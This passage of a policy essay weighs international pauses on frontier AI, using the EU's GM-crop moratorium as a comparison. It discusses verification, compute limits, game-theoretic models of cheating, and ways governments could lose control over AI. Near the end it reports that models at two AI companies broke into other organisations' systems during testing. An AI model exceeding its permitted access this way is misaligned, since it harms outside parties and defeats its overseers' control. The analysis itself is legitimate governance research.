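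The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a different scenario, called Plan A, in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause when AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart in 2040. Companies publish all their AI research, and dozens of them catch up with the leaders. The plan also aims to spread power among more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

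Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction" to discourage cheating. Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that the two sides would place or build large data centres so that someone could disable them if the deal collapsed, before either country gained a decisive advantage.

These plans depend on both the United States and China taking part. The main producers of GM crops stayed out of the Cartagena Protocol, and the EU could not rely on it against exporters that had not joined. Scher and colleagues recognise this problem and expect that even a joint American and Chinese halt would gain only a couple of years if other countries remained free to catch up.

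Better monitoring does not necessarily keep countries in a treaty. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that inspectors can discover a breach but cannot give a government a reason to stay when its leaders or relative power change. He adds that Plan A needs declarations covering about 99 percent of the world's AI computing power, and that the AI Futures Project itself concedes many of the necessary systems do not yet exist.

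Europe's GM restrictions were easier to maintain than an AI treaty would be, because disagreement between governments was enough to keep a new crop out. A government that loses patience with an AI treaty can withdraw and resume training. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic has pointed to agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for a pause. Anthropic said the leading companies would all have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think Anthropic was genuinely calling for a slowdown.

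### How long could an agreement last?

Gan also models how long two rival countries would keep to a joint pause. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if they race, and 3.2 if it secretly advances and succeeds. If the other side discovers the cheating in time, the two countries race. The expected payoff from cheating is therefore 1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of discovery. Cheating stops being worthwhile once *p* reaches about 32 percent.

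That chance depends on how long the other side has to notice. A follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that waits a year before cheating needs only 8.6 months, and one that waits two years needs 5.7. Inspectors then have to work faster, which costs more. In Gan's main example, after 18.9 months, monitoring good enough to prevent cheating costs more than cooperation is worth. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, the agreement can last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

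Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The result that warning time shrinks is more convincing because it follows from the growth in computing power. Shrinking warning time is a particular problem for Plan A, whose pause would last five years. In the comments on the launch post for *AI 2040*, one participant preferred to restrict the supply of chips and thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years. Restricting chips would address the cause of the shrinking warning time, but it would also mean giving up many useful applications of existing AI.

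Better algorithms would also weaken an agreement to limit computing power. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. If a dangerous model needed ten times as much computing power as the agreement allowed, developers could train it within the limit after about two years at the slow rate, or less than seven months at the fast rate. Barnett therefore expects that any restraint lasting more than a few months would need restrictions on research.

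Gene editing exposed a similar weakness in the EU's GM rules, which depend on how breeders make a plant. A limit on training also regulates the method. If developers learn to train models with less computing power, a model could stay within the limit and be just as dangerous. Governments could lower the limit, but they would then have to monitor many more computers.

One critic in the same comments thought Plan A did too little about this because it would publish AI research instead of restricting its spread. Another participant replied that the plan includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. Publishing helps each country see what the other is doing, but it would also give everyone any discovery that made training much cheaper.

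Barnett examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Chips could spread to hidden sites, developers could learn to train one model across many small clusters, or society could become too dependent on AI to accept limits. He considers some of these problems reversible, but thinks progress in algorithms or the release of a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to undo. Training such a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it would take only a few, and a country could never prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. He concludes that governments should preserve the option of restraint now, because they may not recognise when they lose it.

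GM restrictions did not face this deadline to the same degree. India could keep Bt brinjal off the legal market after Bangladesh approved it. Governments that permit AI development now might not be able to restrict it later in the same way. This gives even governments that do not want a pause some reason to prepare early, for example by keeping records of where chips go.

### Is a short delay worth having?

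Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. In Gan's model of how that might work, a year of safety research at the normal rate reduces the danger from every later level of capability by nearly two thirds. If the leading country alone pauses for 12 months and keeps up its safety research, the probability of catastrophe in the model falls from 80 to 29 percent.

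The size of that benefit depends heavily on Gan's assumption that the first country to reach the most advanced AI also ends the danger from its rival, for example by using its AI defensively. Without this assumption, a 24-month pause by both countries still leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe, because the follower's development eventually resumes. His baseline risk is also only a scenario, and a lower baseline would leave less risk for a pause to reduce.

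A delay also helps only if someone uses the time. The EU learned little about GM crops during its moratorium. Adler similarly criticised the pauses at AI companies because he thought the companies still lacked serious preventative controls. A two-day delay is probably too short to achieve much directly, though Lifland sees some value in Anthropic practising its 14-day wait.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) addresses how a government could slow a technology and still learn about it. It distinguishes learning by waiting, which postpones the benefits, from learning by using the technology on a larger scale, which may cause irreversible harm. It considers a company that may know more than its regulator but care less about harm to others, or stand to gain disproportionately if the technology succeeds.

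They prove that the regulator can get the best guaranteed result by capping how fast the company expands and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. If the company goes more slowly, it is because it has learned of a danger or wants to wait for more information, and society is no worse off. They also show that, of all the policies with the same guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

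Under its moratorium, the EU approved no new GM crops. A cap of this kind would have allowed some into fields while scientists watched the results, and would have risen if they found no harm. But Koh and Sanguanmoo's model has one company and one regulator, so it does not show what happens when a rival abroad ignores the cap.

That rival is the main reason to oppose even a short delay. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that AI infrastructure will shape the balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. In the earlier example, the leaders would finish their 12-month pause nine months behind. If the new leaders were less careful, the pause could make an accident or misuse more likely.

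Gan's model supports part of this objection. When he assumes that the follower keeps racing and is half as productive as the leader at safety research, some rules that make the leader safer increase the danger to the world as a whole. One such rule, which Amodei proposes, makes companies wait before using a new model for research. Much of the resulting delay comes late in the race, when AI is already very capable and the follower has the best chance of catching up.

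The GM record is little help in judging this danger. The Americas kept their lead in GM crops during Europe's moratorium, but that gave them no lasting power over Europe. It is also uncertain how much more careful the current AI leaders are. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how, in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic found that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing.

Supporters of a pause can reply that the leaders could resume before rivals overtake them. If they are three months ahead and pause for three months, they delay the frontier by three months without losing the lead to anyone. They could gain more time by making it harder for followers to copy their work or obtain chips. Without such measures, they could pause this way only once, because the followers would have caught up.
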